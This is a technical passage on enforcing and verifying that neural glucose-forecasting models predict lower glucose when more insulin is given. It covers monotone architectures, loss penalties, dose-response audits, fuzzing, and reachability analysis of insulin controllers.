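It predicts 200 mg/dL for doses up to 1 unit, falling to 160 mg/dL at 2 units and staying there for higher doses. M3 excludes this kind of curve. The pattern also makes silent insulin units less likely, because the doses and their first-layer weights no longer have opposite signs.

Sartor and colleagues prove a more general result. ReLU levels off on the left, since it returns zero for every negative number. Its reflection, min(0, z), levels off on the right. They show that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can fit any finite set of points that a monotone function could produce, provided that its layers alternate between the two kinds of unit. The proof builds steps out of pairs of units, such as

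max(0, 1 + min(0, a·x − 0.5))

which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The climb becomes steeper as a grows, and adding up many such steps produces a staircase that passes through all the points. The theorem concerns functions that rise with every input. For an effect like insulin's, a designer feeds in −I in place of I, and inputs such as glucose readings need their own unrestricted part of the network.

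The same paper also removes the need for clipping. Its layer splits the weights W into their positive part W⁺ and their negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b

where σ is a monotone activation such as ReLU. When x rises, σ(x) rises or stays the same. Meanwhile σ(−x) falls or stays the same, but its weights are negative, so that term cannot fall either. The layer is monotone for any weights at all, and training can change them freely. In tests on five public data sets, it matched or beat earlier monotone designs. On heart disease it classified 94% of cases correctly, compared with 89% for a basic monotone network with sigmoid units. On loan defaults the figures were 65.4% and 65.2%. None of the five involves a response to treatment, so its accuracy on glucose records remains to be tested.

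Sigmoid units with non-negative weights are the older way to avoid convexity. They level off on both sides, which slows training when many units start in a flat region. They also limit the range of the output, but this matters little for a sensor that reports only 40 to 400 mg/dL.

Mikulincer and Reichman show that monotone networks can need many more units than unrestricted ones. Requiring monotonicity also excludes several popular designs, including the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network. The proof depends on units that add up weighted inputs, but these designs also multiply one unit's output by another's. When insulin changes both factors, the signs of the weights no longer determine whether the result rises or falls.

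### Keeping the output near a trusted model

Sridhar and colleagues place no restriction on the weights and limit the output instead. Their wrapper uses a trusted model M, which for glucose is the linear model with negative insulin weights, and they build it in four steps:

1. An algorithm called a neural gas chooses representative inputs, which they call memories, from the training data and from extra sampled inputs.
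2. Each memory receives a cell, which contains the inputs that are closer to it than to any neighbouring memory.
3. They run M on sampled inputs from each cell and record its lowest and highest outputs, Lo and Up.
4. For an input in that cell, the wrapped network predicts Lo + σ(f)·(Up − Lo), where f is the network's raw output and σ is a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

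The prediction therefore always lies between Lo and Up. If M's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and no cell is more than d across, the prediction differs from M's by at most L·d. Sampling may miss M's true extremes, but this only narrows the allowed range, so the guarantee still holds.

The weak point is the width of the cells, because the widest cell limits how tight the guarantee can be. The glucose network has 30 inputs, and halving the range of each one would create about a billion cells. The largest version used only 2,000 memories. This is partly offset because real histories occupy only a small part of the possible range.

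Like any limit on the distance from M, the wrapper does not guarantee the direction of small responses. It can even make predicted glucose rise when insulin increases. If the extra insulin moves the input into a cell whose memory has higher glucose, that cell's Lo may be above the old prediction and force the new one up.

In tests, the wrapper made wrong-signed responses to insulin much smaller. Sridhar and colleagues trained on 18,750 samples from a simulated patient and then added insulin to test histories. The largest wrong-signed response was 3.84 for the ordinary network, 0.92 for the wrapped network with 1,000 memories and 0.18 with 2,000 (the paper gives no unit). The average fell from 1.3 to 0.003. The insulin increases were random and applied only to test histories, so larger violations may exist for other inputs.

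Accuracy on the simulated data was about the same with and without the wrapper. The paper also proves that if the unwrapped network is always within ε of the truth, the wrapped one is within 2ε plus an amount proportional to the width of the widest cell. The theorem assumes that the patient also stays close to M. A real patient may not behave like a linear model, and the wrapper would then hold back a correct forecast.

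### Physiological equations inside the network

Another approach gives the network some or all of the equations that physiologists use. It matters whether the equations determine what the network can compute or only add a term to its training loss, the quantity that training minimises.

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) uses both the network's structure and its training loss to enforce physiological requirements. A digital twin is a model fitted to one person for trying out treatments. The paper's twin starts from a shared model of ten small networks, one for each compartment in the physiological equations, such as insulin under the skin or glucose in the plasma. Each network receives only the quantities in its compartment's equation and outputs a rate of change. Insulin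 from the pump can therefore affect glucose only through the compartments for insulin under the skin and in the plasma.

The structure does not fix the sign of any effect, but training encouraged the right signs by comparing the network's compartments with those of a simulator. Nearly all of the simulator's compartments can be observed, unlike a patient's. In patient records, the correlation between meals and insulin causes networks to learn wrong effects. The simulated boluses weakened this correlation because they came up to 45 minutes late and were sometimes too large or too small.

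The researchers then checked the small networks with a paired network and a mixed-integer solver. They took each property from the corresponding equation. For example, the more insulin there is under the skin, the faster that amount must fall. Two of the ten networks passed for every tested input, and the other eight had small violations, at most 0.02 mg/dL for plasma glucose. The researchers treated violations smaller than the smallest change in the training data as zero, partly because the solver cannot resolve such small differences.

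These results do not prove that extra insulin never raises the twin's predicted glucose. In the equations, insulin lowers plasma glucose by moving it into other tissue, but some of that glucose later returns and raises the plasma level again. Correct signs in every compartment do not determine which effect is larger.

The personal part of the twin is a bigger gap, because the formal check covered only the shared model. For each person, another network with three hidden layers adds a correction to the rate at which glucose changes. Its inputs include two of the compartments that carry insulin's effect, and nothing restricts its response to them. The correction is also large. Actual mean glucose was 147 mg/dL, the shared model alone gave 165, and the complete twins gave 149.

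The other two models rely on the loss alone. In *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling*, De Carli, Licini and colleagues (2025) trained a GRU for each of ten simulated adults. Half the weight in the loss went to prediction error and a quarter to disagreement with a linear glucose model. The last quarter went to violations of other requirements, including negative amounts of insulin or food in the body. The trained networks still sometimes predicted values below zero. De Carli and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between the terms, which favoured fitting the measurements.

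The PMB-NN of Zhang and colleagues trains a network alongside a short physiological equation whose signs are fixed. The loss is the sum of the network's error and the network's disagreement with the equation. After training, only the network's forecast is used. Minimising this disagreement also adjusts the equation's coefficients, so the equation can shift towards a network that responds weakly to insulin.

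| Model | Role of physiology | Data | Accuracy | Response to changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin (Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues) | Structure fixes which quantities interact, and the loss encourages the signs | 323,400 simulated days, then records of 394 people | RMSE of 27, 41 and 54 mg/dL at 30, 60 and 120 minutes | Curves for three meal sizes and three bolus ratios, without a count of wrong signs |
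| Biology-informed recurrent network (De Carli and colleagues) | Encouraged by the loss | 10 simulated adults | Median goodness of fit of 46.7, where 100 is perfect | No test reported |
| PMB-NN (Zhang and colleagues) | Encouraged by the loss | 25 people, 6 to 8 weeks each | Median absolute error of 15 to 16, 24 to 25 and 30 to 32 mg/dL at the same times | Expected direction in 85% of tests with a correction bolus and 57% with more active insulin |

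The accuracy figures cannot be used to rank the models, because they use different measures and come from different patients. The twin also has an advantage in forecasting, because its simulation receives the meals and doses that occur during the forecast period. Its food records needed extensive correction, and only 11,205 of the 44,133 reported meals kept their original size and time after processing with a meal-detection algorithm.

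According to the caption for the twin's treatment curves, higher insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios reduce glucose after a meal. But the ratios are in grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, so a higher ratio means less insulin and should raise glucose. "Higher" in the caption probably means more insulin, but counting the responses with the wrong sign in each twin would remove the doubt.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the most informative about the loss, because it also tests the same network without the physiological term. That network responded to a correction bolus in the expected direction in 71% of tests, and adding the term raised that by 14 percentage points. The equation alone reached 100%, because its signs are fixed. At 60 minutes, the equation's median error was higher than PMB-NN's by 1.5 mg/dL on records without basal insulin and by 3 mg/dL on records with it. A designer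 of a dosing device could reasonably accept that larger error to guarantee that predictions respond in the right direction.

The two terms in PMB-NN's loss also conflicted. Zhang and colleagues compared the directions in which the terms pushed the network's weights, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and found a median of −0.90 with basal records and −0.83 without. Some conflict is normal, because the two pushes cancel exactly at the minimum of any sum of two losses. This conflict means that the trained network is a compromise between fitting the records and following the physiology.

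### Penalties for wrong-signed responses

A simpler penalty needs no physiological equation. For N training records with histories x_i, doses I_i and measured outcomes y_i, a typical loss is

(1/N) Σ (F(x_i, I_i) − y_i)² + (λ/N) Σ max(0, F(x_i, I_i + s) − F(x_i, I_i))²

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second is zero for a record if s extra units of insulin lower the prediction or leave it unchanged, and it grows with the square of any rise. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The method works with any architecture, including LSTMs. It needs no measured glucose for the higher dose, because the second term compares two predictions.

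A penalty of zero proves only that the network behaved correctly at the tested points with the tested step. The prediction of the invented network from the first section falls with doses up to 1 unit and then rises. With s = 0.1, its penalty is zero on any set of records whose doses are all 0.9 units or less. In the trial data, few of the tested points would include a bolus. Proving monotonicity from single points would require testing one in every linear region of the network, and the verifier is designed to cover those regions.

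A small nonzero penalty can hide a serious violation. If one record in 10,000 produces a rise of 25 mg/dL and the others produce none, the average squared rise is only 0.06.

Sartor and colleagues note that such penalties usually enforce monotonicity only on data like the training set. *HardNet* (2024) likewise reports that penalties for logical constraints are easy to add but guarantee nothing, while constraints built into the prediction layer always hold. Developers can improve coverage by adding artificial inputs, such as recorded glucose histories paired with doses that nobody took. The penalty then applies to large doses too, though still only at the chosen points.

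### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier can choose those points. Developers can combine it with a penalty in a cycle:

1. Train the network with the penalty.
2. Run the verifier on the paired network for each insulin entry.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add that pair of inputs to the penalty term, perhaps with nearby pairs, and continue training.
4. Repeat until the verifier proves the property for every entry.

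For M2, the first pair might be the recorded history ending at 43 mg/dL, with its smaller and larger doses.

The cycle changes only the network, unlike tuning a property until a network passes. The property and the domain stay fixed, so the final proof is as good as one for a network that passed the first time.

However, the cycle may never reach a proof. Correcting one violation can create another nearby, and each round requires a full run of the verifier. Sartor and colleagues warn that certification can require a prohibitive amount of computation. The amount should be manageable for networks as small as M1 and M2, but much less so for a large recurrent network.

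Training also tends to shrink violations without fully removing them, as the digital twin's small networks illustrate. Penalising any response that falls by less than a small margin helps keep the network from finishing exactly on the boundary. The margin also discourages the easiest way to eliminate counterexamples, which is to stop responding to insulin.

### Choosing a method

Developers can combine these methods. For example, sign constraints can enforce the direction of insulin's effect, while a verifier checks the rate limit and the minimum response. The table lists the methods from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

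| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | How it can fail | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-constrained ReLU network, as in M3 | Extra insulin never raises the prediction, for any input | Only convex response curves | It may hardly respond to insulin | Small dosing models whose response flattens with dose |
| Monotone network with alternating units | The same | More units, and no LSTM or GRU | It may hardly respond to insulin | Dosing models that need S-shaped curves |
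| Retraining on counterexamples | Any property the verifier proves, within the chosen domain | Repeated verifier runs | It may never reach a proof | Small ReLU networks, and properties beyond direction |
| Output wrapper | The prediction stays within a set distance of a trusted model | It inherits the trusted model's errors | Small doses can still have the wrong sign | Cases where a trusted model captures many facts at once |
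| Compartment structure | Only certain quantities can affect one another | Training needs simulated values for hidden compartments | Signs can be wrong, especially in personal corrections | Simulating a patient over several hours |
| Penalty in the loss | None | Some accuracy, and tuning of λ | Violations remain away from the training points | Alarms, or preparation for verification |

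## Testing models for which proof is out of reach

Kushner and colleagues could prove or refute the direction of insulin's effect because their networks were tiny and took only half an hour of data as input. Many current glucose models are far larger, keep an internal state from one reading to the next, and make long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as inputs. Current verifiers are unlikely to prove or refute monotonicity for such a model over a realistic input domain. Developers can still test the model by changing the treatment in its inputs and checking whether its predictions move in the wrong direction.

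### Why recurrent and attention-based models resist proof

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained a typical recurrent model, an LSTM with two layers of 128 units, for each of 25 patients. Each model takes six hours of data in five-minute steps, with eight values at each step, including glucose, the basal rate and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body. Each has 576 inputs and about 200,000 weights, compared with 14 and about 200 in Kushner's basic network.

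LSTM units contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to output. The network multiplies each gate by another quantity that also depends on the inputs. A verifier can split a ReLU unit into two linear cases, but no finite number of linear cases reproduces a product of two varying quantities. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) describes these products as a significant burden for verification. In an LSTM of this size, a single forecast takes 18,432 unit updates (72 × 2 × 128), or twice that in a paired network, and each update involves five curved functions and three products.

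Bound propagation can still handle curves and products, but in a recurrent network the error in each bound carries over to the next step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the error by splitting a unit's range at zero and bounding the two halves separately. Because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of splits, they split only the units that seem to matter most, starting with the earliest steps. They tested the method on simple recurrent networks without gates that classify images and pen strokes. Each proof covered only small changes to one input sequence, whereas a proof of a glucose property has to cover every plausible history.

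Some newer glucose forecasters are transformers. Their attention layers multiply pairs of learned quantities to score how relevant each time step is to the others, then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to these two operations. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves part of the problem by computing the exact worst case of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has a known range. But it treats the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same inputs, and a monotonicity check relies on tracking those shared inputs.

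According to their developers, whose descriptions Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support both recurrent networks and transformers, and NNV supports recurrent networks. A verifier that supports a design may still fail to finish a proof. The competition's overview of its benchmarks lists no recurrent network. One benchmark has two vision transformers, which its designers cut down to two or three layers because they are hard to verify. In its problems, each pixel can change by only one brightness level out of 256.

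When a model forecasts from its own earlier predictions, a property that holds for one step may fail over several. Suppose a model predicts the difference between glucose and its usual level in five minutes as 1.6 times the latest difference, minus 0.9 times the one before, minus 10 mg/dL for each unit of insulin just given. Extra insulin always lowers the next prediction. But if we run the model forward after one extra unit, the predictions are lower by 10, 16, 17, 12 and 5 mg/dL over the first five steps, and higher by 4 mg/dL at the sixth.

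Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sign constraints like those in M3, the one network that passed Kushner's check, hold at every step of such a forecast, which is true of each step on its own. Over several steps, the direction of an input's effect is guaranteed only if the prediction also never falls when a past glucose reading rises. M3's weights on glucose can have any sign, so the constraints don't ensure this. A network needs a negative weight on an older reading to continue a trend, for example to predict 100 after readings of 120 and 110.

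### How to run a dose-response audit

A dose-response audit changes a treatment input in steps and records the direction and size of the model's response. It needs only the ability to run the model, so it works for any architecture. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs as follows:

1. They drew ten six-hour histories at random from the last fifth of each patient's record, which training had not used, and gave every model the same ten.
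2. At the start of the forecast, they added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units to the insulin still active in the body.
3. They ran the model forward for two hours in 24 steps, feeding each prediction back in, while the added insulin decayed with a time constant of 180 minutes.
4. For each dose, they averaged the two-hour change in glucose over the ten histories. They then fitted a straight line through the five averages. Its slope, in mg/dL per unit, should be negative.
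5. They counted how often the response moved the wrong way from one dose to the next, since a falling line can hide a reversal in the middle.
6. They compared the slopes with the patients' known insulin sensitivity.

For carbohydrate, they added 15, 30, 60 or 90 grams and expected glucose to rise with the dose.

The fourth step measures the change in glucose from the start of the forecast to its end. This does not distort the slope, because every dose is tested on the same histories, so any change that would have happened without the added insulin cancels out. It does affect another score, the fraction of doses after which glucose falls. A model that ignores insulin but predicts a fall from a high starting level would get a perfect score. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the analysis against forecasts without the added insulin and report the same conclusions. It is safer to subtract those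 forecasts in the original analysis.

The choice of doses determines which errors the audit can find. The smallest dose here was 2 units, but the published violations in Kushner's network M2 appeared at less than a third of a unit. The largest was 15 units, which would imply an impossible fall of more than 1,000 mg/dL in the most insulin-sensitive Manchester patient, whose glucose drops by about 73 mg/dL per unit. Scaling the doses to each patient's sensitivity would avoid this, and adding a few steps of 0.1 units would cover the small doses that automated systems deliver.

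Zhang and colleagues used smaller steps, from 0.5 to 2 units of insulin. They added correction boluses only when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, and 5 to 20 grams of rescue carbohydrate only when it was at most 80 mg/dL, which is when people take them. But an audit for a dosing device should also test adding insulin at low glucose, where getting the sign of its predicted effect wrong does the most harm.

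A developer needs a reference value that does not come from ordinary patient logs to judge the size of the response. In the simulated records of Namazi and Shakeri, glucose rose by 65.5 mg/dL for each extra unit of basal insulin and by 7.5 mg/dL for each extra unit of bolus insulin. When they changed the insulin deliberately, glucose fell by 11.5 and 3.3 mg/dL per unit, respectively. A simulator can therefore supply the response that a model of a virtual patient should show. For a real patient, the nearest substitute is clinical insulin sensitivity, adjusted for how much of a dose acts within the forecast period.

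### Accuracy and treatment response in 25 patients

Ibrahim and colleagues audited models of 13 people from a University of Manchester data set and 12 from OhioT1DM, a widely used set with eight weeks of data per person. They settled the method on the Manchester data before applying it to OhioT1DM, so the second group is the fairer test. For each person, they trained six versions of a network from five random starting points (seeds) each, for a total of 750 networks.

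Two of the ingredients they varied matter most here. One was a penalty in the training loss for predictions that rise when active insulin is 1.5 times higher, or fall when active carbohydrate is 1.5 times higher. The other was masking, which hides some glucose readings during training so that the network has to rely more on insulin and food. Each cell in the table gives the Manchester figure first, then the OhioT1DM figure.

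| Model | RMSE at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | RMSE at 120 minutes (mg/dL) | Insulin slope (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the latest reading | 41.1 / 39.5 | 58.9 / 58.4 | 0, by construction |
| Linear regression | 36.9 / 43.6 | 52.6 / 89.1 | Not reported |
| Plain LSTM | 43.0 / 40.2 | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 |
| LSTM with masking | 45.5 / 51.7 | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 |
| LSTM with penalty | 49.0 / 54.5 | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 |
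| LSTM with both | 46.3 / 52.1 | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 |

At five minutes ahead, the plain LSTM had the lowest error of the six networks, 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 mg/dL in OhioT1DM. The version with both ingredients had errors of 8.86 and 12.29 mg/dL, respectively. At 60 and 120 minutes, repeating the latest reading gave a lower error than every network in both groups. A developer who chose a model for its accuracy at those horizons would often end up with one that cannot respond to insulin.

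The networks' error comes partly from training them to predict one step and then chaining 24 steps together. When the researchers trained the plain LSTM further on its own chained predictions, its two-hour error fell to 60.1 and 63.5 mg/dL, still above that of the repeated reading. They conclude only that patient-specific recurrent models that forecast step by step do worse than the repeated reading. Kushner's networks, which predict 60 minutes ahead directly, did better than the repeated reading, with an RMSE about 10 mg/dL lower.

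The penalty changed the model's response to insulin. With both the penalty and masking, the average slope was negative in both groups, and only one patient in Manchester and none in OhioT1DM had a slope with the wrong sign. With masking alone, the average slope was positive in both groups, and the slope had the wrong sign for 6 of 13 patients in Manchester and 5 of 12 in OhioT1DM. In one simulated overdose of 15 units, this version predicted that glucose would rise into the high range. However, its average slope in Manchester was close to zero (+0.07), and the slopes varied widely between patients.

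Masking made the average slope less negative with or without the penalty, probably because it makes the network depend more on its insulin and food inputs, and so on the misleading association between boluses and rising glucose. The study did not test this explanation. The missing penalty alone does not explain the wrong average sign, because the plain LSTM also has no penalty and its average slope is slightly negative. Masking also seems to account for most of the lost accuracy at five minutes. The penalty alone increased the error by less than half a mg/dL at five minutes, but by 11 and 20 mg/dL at two hours.

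The version with both masking and the penalty had a significantly steeper slope than the plain LSTM in OhioT1DM (p = 0.042) but not in Manchester (p = 0.115). Its improvement over the version with masking alone was significant in both groups. Similar proportions of the plain networks had slopes with the wrong sign, 3 of 12 in OhioT1DM and 3 of 13 in Manchester. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the penalty helps more when patients have less active insulin in their records, but they found no such pattern and did not explain why the improvement over the plain LSTM was significant in only one group.

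The carbohydrate audit gave the same ranking. Across the three steps between doses, predictions from the version with both ingredients moved the wrong way an average of 0.11 times in Manchester and 0.15 times in OhioT1DM. The plain LSTM averaged 0.77 and 0.30, and the version with masking alone averaged 0.94 and 0.90.

The audit and the penalty both raise the estimate of active insulin, so the penalty trains the network on something close to the test. A more demanding audit would enter a bolus in the pump record and recalculate every input that depends on it. The penalty also cannot teach the network how to respond to a first dose, because it multiplies the estimate by 1.5, which changes nothing when no insulin is active.

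Ibrahim and colleagues state that the audit checks only the direction of the response, not its size or timing. Across the Manchester patients in their data, the slope was barely correlated with known insulin sensitivity (rank correlation 0.16, p = 0.60). The slopes are also smaller than expected. These patients' sensitivity averages 32 mg/dL per unit, and under the audit's decay formula about half of a dose is used up within two hours, which suggests a fall of roughly 16 mg/dL per unit. The version with both ingredients predicts about 5 mg/dL per unit. Absorption delays would lower the expected fall somewhat, but a controller that relied on this model could still give far too much insulin even though the model passed every test of direction.

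### Searching for violations

Ten random histories per patient can easily miss a rare violation. A developer can instead search for one by maximising the rise in predicted glucose that extra insulin causes, the same quantity that a verifier bounds. The search starts from a recorded history and calculates how each input affects the rise, which standard training software can do for an LSTM or a transformer, even through 24 chained steps. The search then moves the inputs slightly in the direction that increases the rise, resets any that have left the input domain, and repeats. Running it from many histories reduces the chance of getting stuck at a local maximum.

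A violation found this way is as conclusive as one found by a verifier, but finding none is much weaker evidence than a proof. For example, SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition, contains problems with counterexamples deliberately planted to be hard to find with this kind of search.

Fuzzing does not need the gradients. It is a software-testing method that alters inputs at random and keeps the alterations that produce new behaviour. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzing the brain*, applied it to networks that convert camera images into electrical pulses for visual implants, which stimulate the retina or the brain's visual cortex to give blind people some sight. They checked four limits:

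| Limit | Retinal implant | Cortical implant |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pulse duration must fit between the start of one pulse and the next | Checked on each electrode | Cannot fail, because the timing is fixed |
| Charge per electrode | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
| Total current at any instant | 6 milliamperes | 3.6 milliamperes |
| Electrodes active at once | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

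Each search began with a few images. The program picked one, made ten altered copies by rotating, blurring, brightening or adding noise, and ran the network on each. It recorded every output that broke a limit. It kept an altered image as a new starting point if the image increased coverage, a measure of how much behaviour the tests have explored. One of the two most effective measures expressed each quantity as a fraction of its limit, divided the possible fractions into bins, and counted the bins that some test had reached. This favoured images whose outputs reached new levels of severity. The other divided the range of each output into bins and counted them in the same way. Searches using either one found more varied violations than random images or older measures based on activity inside the network.

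In one retinal network trained without safety terms, the search found more than 500,000 pulses that were physically impossible or carried too much charge. Ordinary testing could miss a whole category of error. For example, none of 10,000 standard test images made the retinal model produce an impossible pulse, but fuzzing showed that it could. Reducing one kind of violation sometimes increased another. Penalising both long pulses and high frequencies during training led to fewer impossible pulses but more charge violations.

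The count of 500,000 is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately looks for violations and can find many near-copies of the same fault. One strategy, which only made small changes around the worst image, found far more violations than the others, but they were the least varied. Downing and colleagues therefore scored both the number of violations and how widely they were spread.

The method would need some changes for glucose models. The search would start from recorded histories and alter them in ways that could happen in use, such as a sensor dropout, a late bolus or an unrecorded snack. Each implant limit applies to a single output, but testing the direction of insulin's effect requires running the model twice on each altered history, with different doses. Coverage could then be the number of different sizes of wrong-signed rise that the search had reached in each glucose range.

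### What passing tests supports

Random tests support a numerical claim about failure rates. Suppose a model responds to insulin in the wrong direction for a fraction p of all histories in some population. If we draw n histories independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that n passes leave plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

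For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 independent passes, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model that makes a prediction every five minutes makes 288 a day, so at that rate it would still give a wrong-signed response about every 12 days.

The limit applies only to the population from which the tests were drawn. Finding no impossible pulse in 10,000 images puts the rate below 0.03% for images like those, but fuzzing can still find such pulses in altered images. A glucose controller raises the same problem because it uses the model to evaluate doses that patients did not take, and histories drawn from patients' logs do not represent those cases. The formula also does not apply to a guided search that finds nothing, because the search does not draw its inputs at random from any population.

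The tests must also be independent, and histories from a few patients are not. Two six-hour histories that start five minutes apart share 71 of their 72 readings. Even histories from different weeks reflect the same person's habits and, with patient-specific models, test the same network. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where m is the number of tests per patient and r is the correlation between results from the same patient. With 12 patients, 1,000 histories each and a modest r of 0.1, the 12,000 tests count as about 119 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.025% to 2.5%. If every test passes, the developer can't estimate r from the results and has to assume a value.

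Ibrahim and colleagues count each patient as one observation, however many histories and seeds that patient contributes, to avoid inflating the evidence. None of the 12 OhioT1DM patients had a wrong-signed average slope with the full model. Solving the formula exactly for n = 12 gives an upper limit of 22%, so even if these 12 were a random sample of patients, more than one in five others could get a network with the wrong sign. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 patients with no failures.

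## From a conforming model to a safe dosing device

A device can give harmful doses even if its glucose model responds to insulin in the right direction for every patient. The doses also depend on the model's accuracy, the controller's search, the sensor, the pump and the patient's body. A developer therefore has to reason about the closed loop, in which each dose changes the patient's glucose and the next sensor reading leads to the next dose.

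### What the right direction guarantees about doses

Suppose a controller picks the insulin dose I whose glucose forecast F(x, I) is closest to a target T, and F never rises as I increases. If the forecast without insulin is already at or below T, any dose either lowers it further or leaves it unchanged. Zero is therefore at least as good as any other dose, and a small penalty per unit of insulin breaks ties in favour of zero. Proving that F never rises with I thus also proves that the controller gives no insulin when the forecast without it is at or below T.

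Monotonicity also makes it easier to enforce a limit on pessimistic forecasts. The controller of Dutta and colleagues accepts a plan only if a network's pessimistic glucose forecast stays above 70 mg/dL. If that network is monotone and a dose passes this check, every smaller dose passes too, so the acceptable doses form an unbroken range from zero to some maximum. If even zero insulin fails the check, the device needs a separate rule, such as stopping the pump and sounding an alarm.

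But a forecast with these guarantees can still be wrong. Suppose a monotone model predicts a glucose level of 180 mg/dL for a patient who is heading for 50, perhaps because the patient has been running and the model has no input for exercise. The model correctly predicts that insulin lowers glucose, but a controller with a target of 120 will choose enough insulin to lower it by 60 mg/dL, when the patient needs sugar.

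The choice of training data can make this error more likely. Dutta and colleagues discarded from their clinical records every night on which a patient had low glucose and took sugar to treat it. This keeps the network from learning that glucose recovers on its own, but it also removes many real lows from the pessimistic network's training data. The rate of hypoglycaemia in their simulated runs was only 2%, but in some of those runs the network that stood in for the patient was trained on the same selected nights, so its training data also contained few lows.

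### Carrying sets of patients through the loop

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could enter from a given set of starting states. For insulin, a state consists of the patient's glucose and the amount of insulin in each part of the body. One round of the calculation has four steps:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as all patients with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL.
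2. Find every dose the controller could give them, allowing for sensor error.
3. Use the physiological equations to calculate where each combination of state and dose leads over the next five minutes, and enclose the results in a new set.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe region, such as glucose below 70 mg/dL. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2.

If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, no patient described by the equations and the starting set can enter it during that period. An overlap may be a false alarm, because the enclosing sets usually contain some states that no patient can reach.

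These extra states accumulate because each round starts from the enclosure that the last one produced. Suppose a controller moves glucose halfway towards 120 mg/dL at every step. Patients who start between 140 and 160 will be between 130 and 140 after one step, a fall of 10 to 20. A crude calculation subtracts the range of falls from the starting range and gives 120 to 150. This is too wide because it combines, for example, a patient at 140 with the fall of 20 that only a patient at 160 would have.

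| Steps | True range (mg/dL) | Calculated range (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 to 160 | 140 to 160 |
| 1 | 130 to 140 | 120 to 150 |
| 2 | 125 to 130 | 105 to 150 |
| 3 | 122.5 to 125 | 90 to 157.5 |
| 5 | 120.6 to 121.3 | 45 to 197 |

After five steps, the calculation gives a false warning of severe hypoglycaemia for patients who never go below 120. The same mistake causes false alarms when a single-network verifier bounds two copies of a glucose network separately. According to *POLAR-Express* (2023), a tight result requires tracking how states depend on one another, both around the loop and from one step to the next. The star sets of Tran and colleagues do this by describing the patient's state and the controller's output with the same variables. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) treats the whole unrolled loop as one function instead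 of chaining sets. It bounds how fast the function's output can change with its input, then searches for the highest and lowest values.

### An insulin controller followed overnight

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) applies reachability analysis to a simple insulin controller. The controller, which has no neural network, switches between five fixed insulin rates according to the glucose reading and stops delivery when the reading is low. The patient is represented by a slightly simplified Dalla Man model, starting with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL and a meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The analysis covers the next 12 hours in five-minute steps and allows each sensor reading to be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.

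Their tool, Flow\*, describes each set by a polynomial plus a small error interval, which preserves most of the dependencies between variables. When a set of patients spans several insulin rates, the analysis splits it and follows each part. It later merges parts that belong to the same moment, because their number would otherwise explode, and loses some precision in doing so. Each run took between 223 and 316 seconds. Chen and colleagues tried two sets of insulin rates, with these results:

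| Claim | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never rises above 300 mg/dL | Not proved | Proved |
| Glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL for the last two hours | Not proved | Not proved |

With the lower rates, the calculated sets extended above 300 mg/dL, but none of the simulated runs did, so this may be a false alarm. Chen and colleagues describe the last claim as violated, but a calculated set that extends outside the range does not prove a violation by itself.

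The proofs apply to one published set of patient parameters and assume a single meal and no exercise. The equations leave out the body's glucagon response. To make the calculation manageable, Chen and colleagues replaced the equations for digestion with a fitted curve. They did not add the curve's error to the computed sets, arguing that the original equations are only an approximation too. They offer the controller as a benchmark for verification tools and do not propose it for clinical use.

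### Neural controllers and imperfect models

Replacing the five rules with a neural network makes the second step of each round harder, because the tool has to bound the network's output over a whole set of states. Tran and colleagues did this for a network that controls the speed of a car following another car. They analyzed the five seconds after the front car brakes, in 50 steps. They split the front car's possible starting speeds into six ranges and used two models of the cars.

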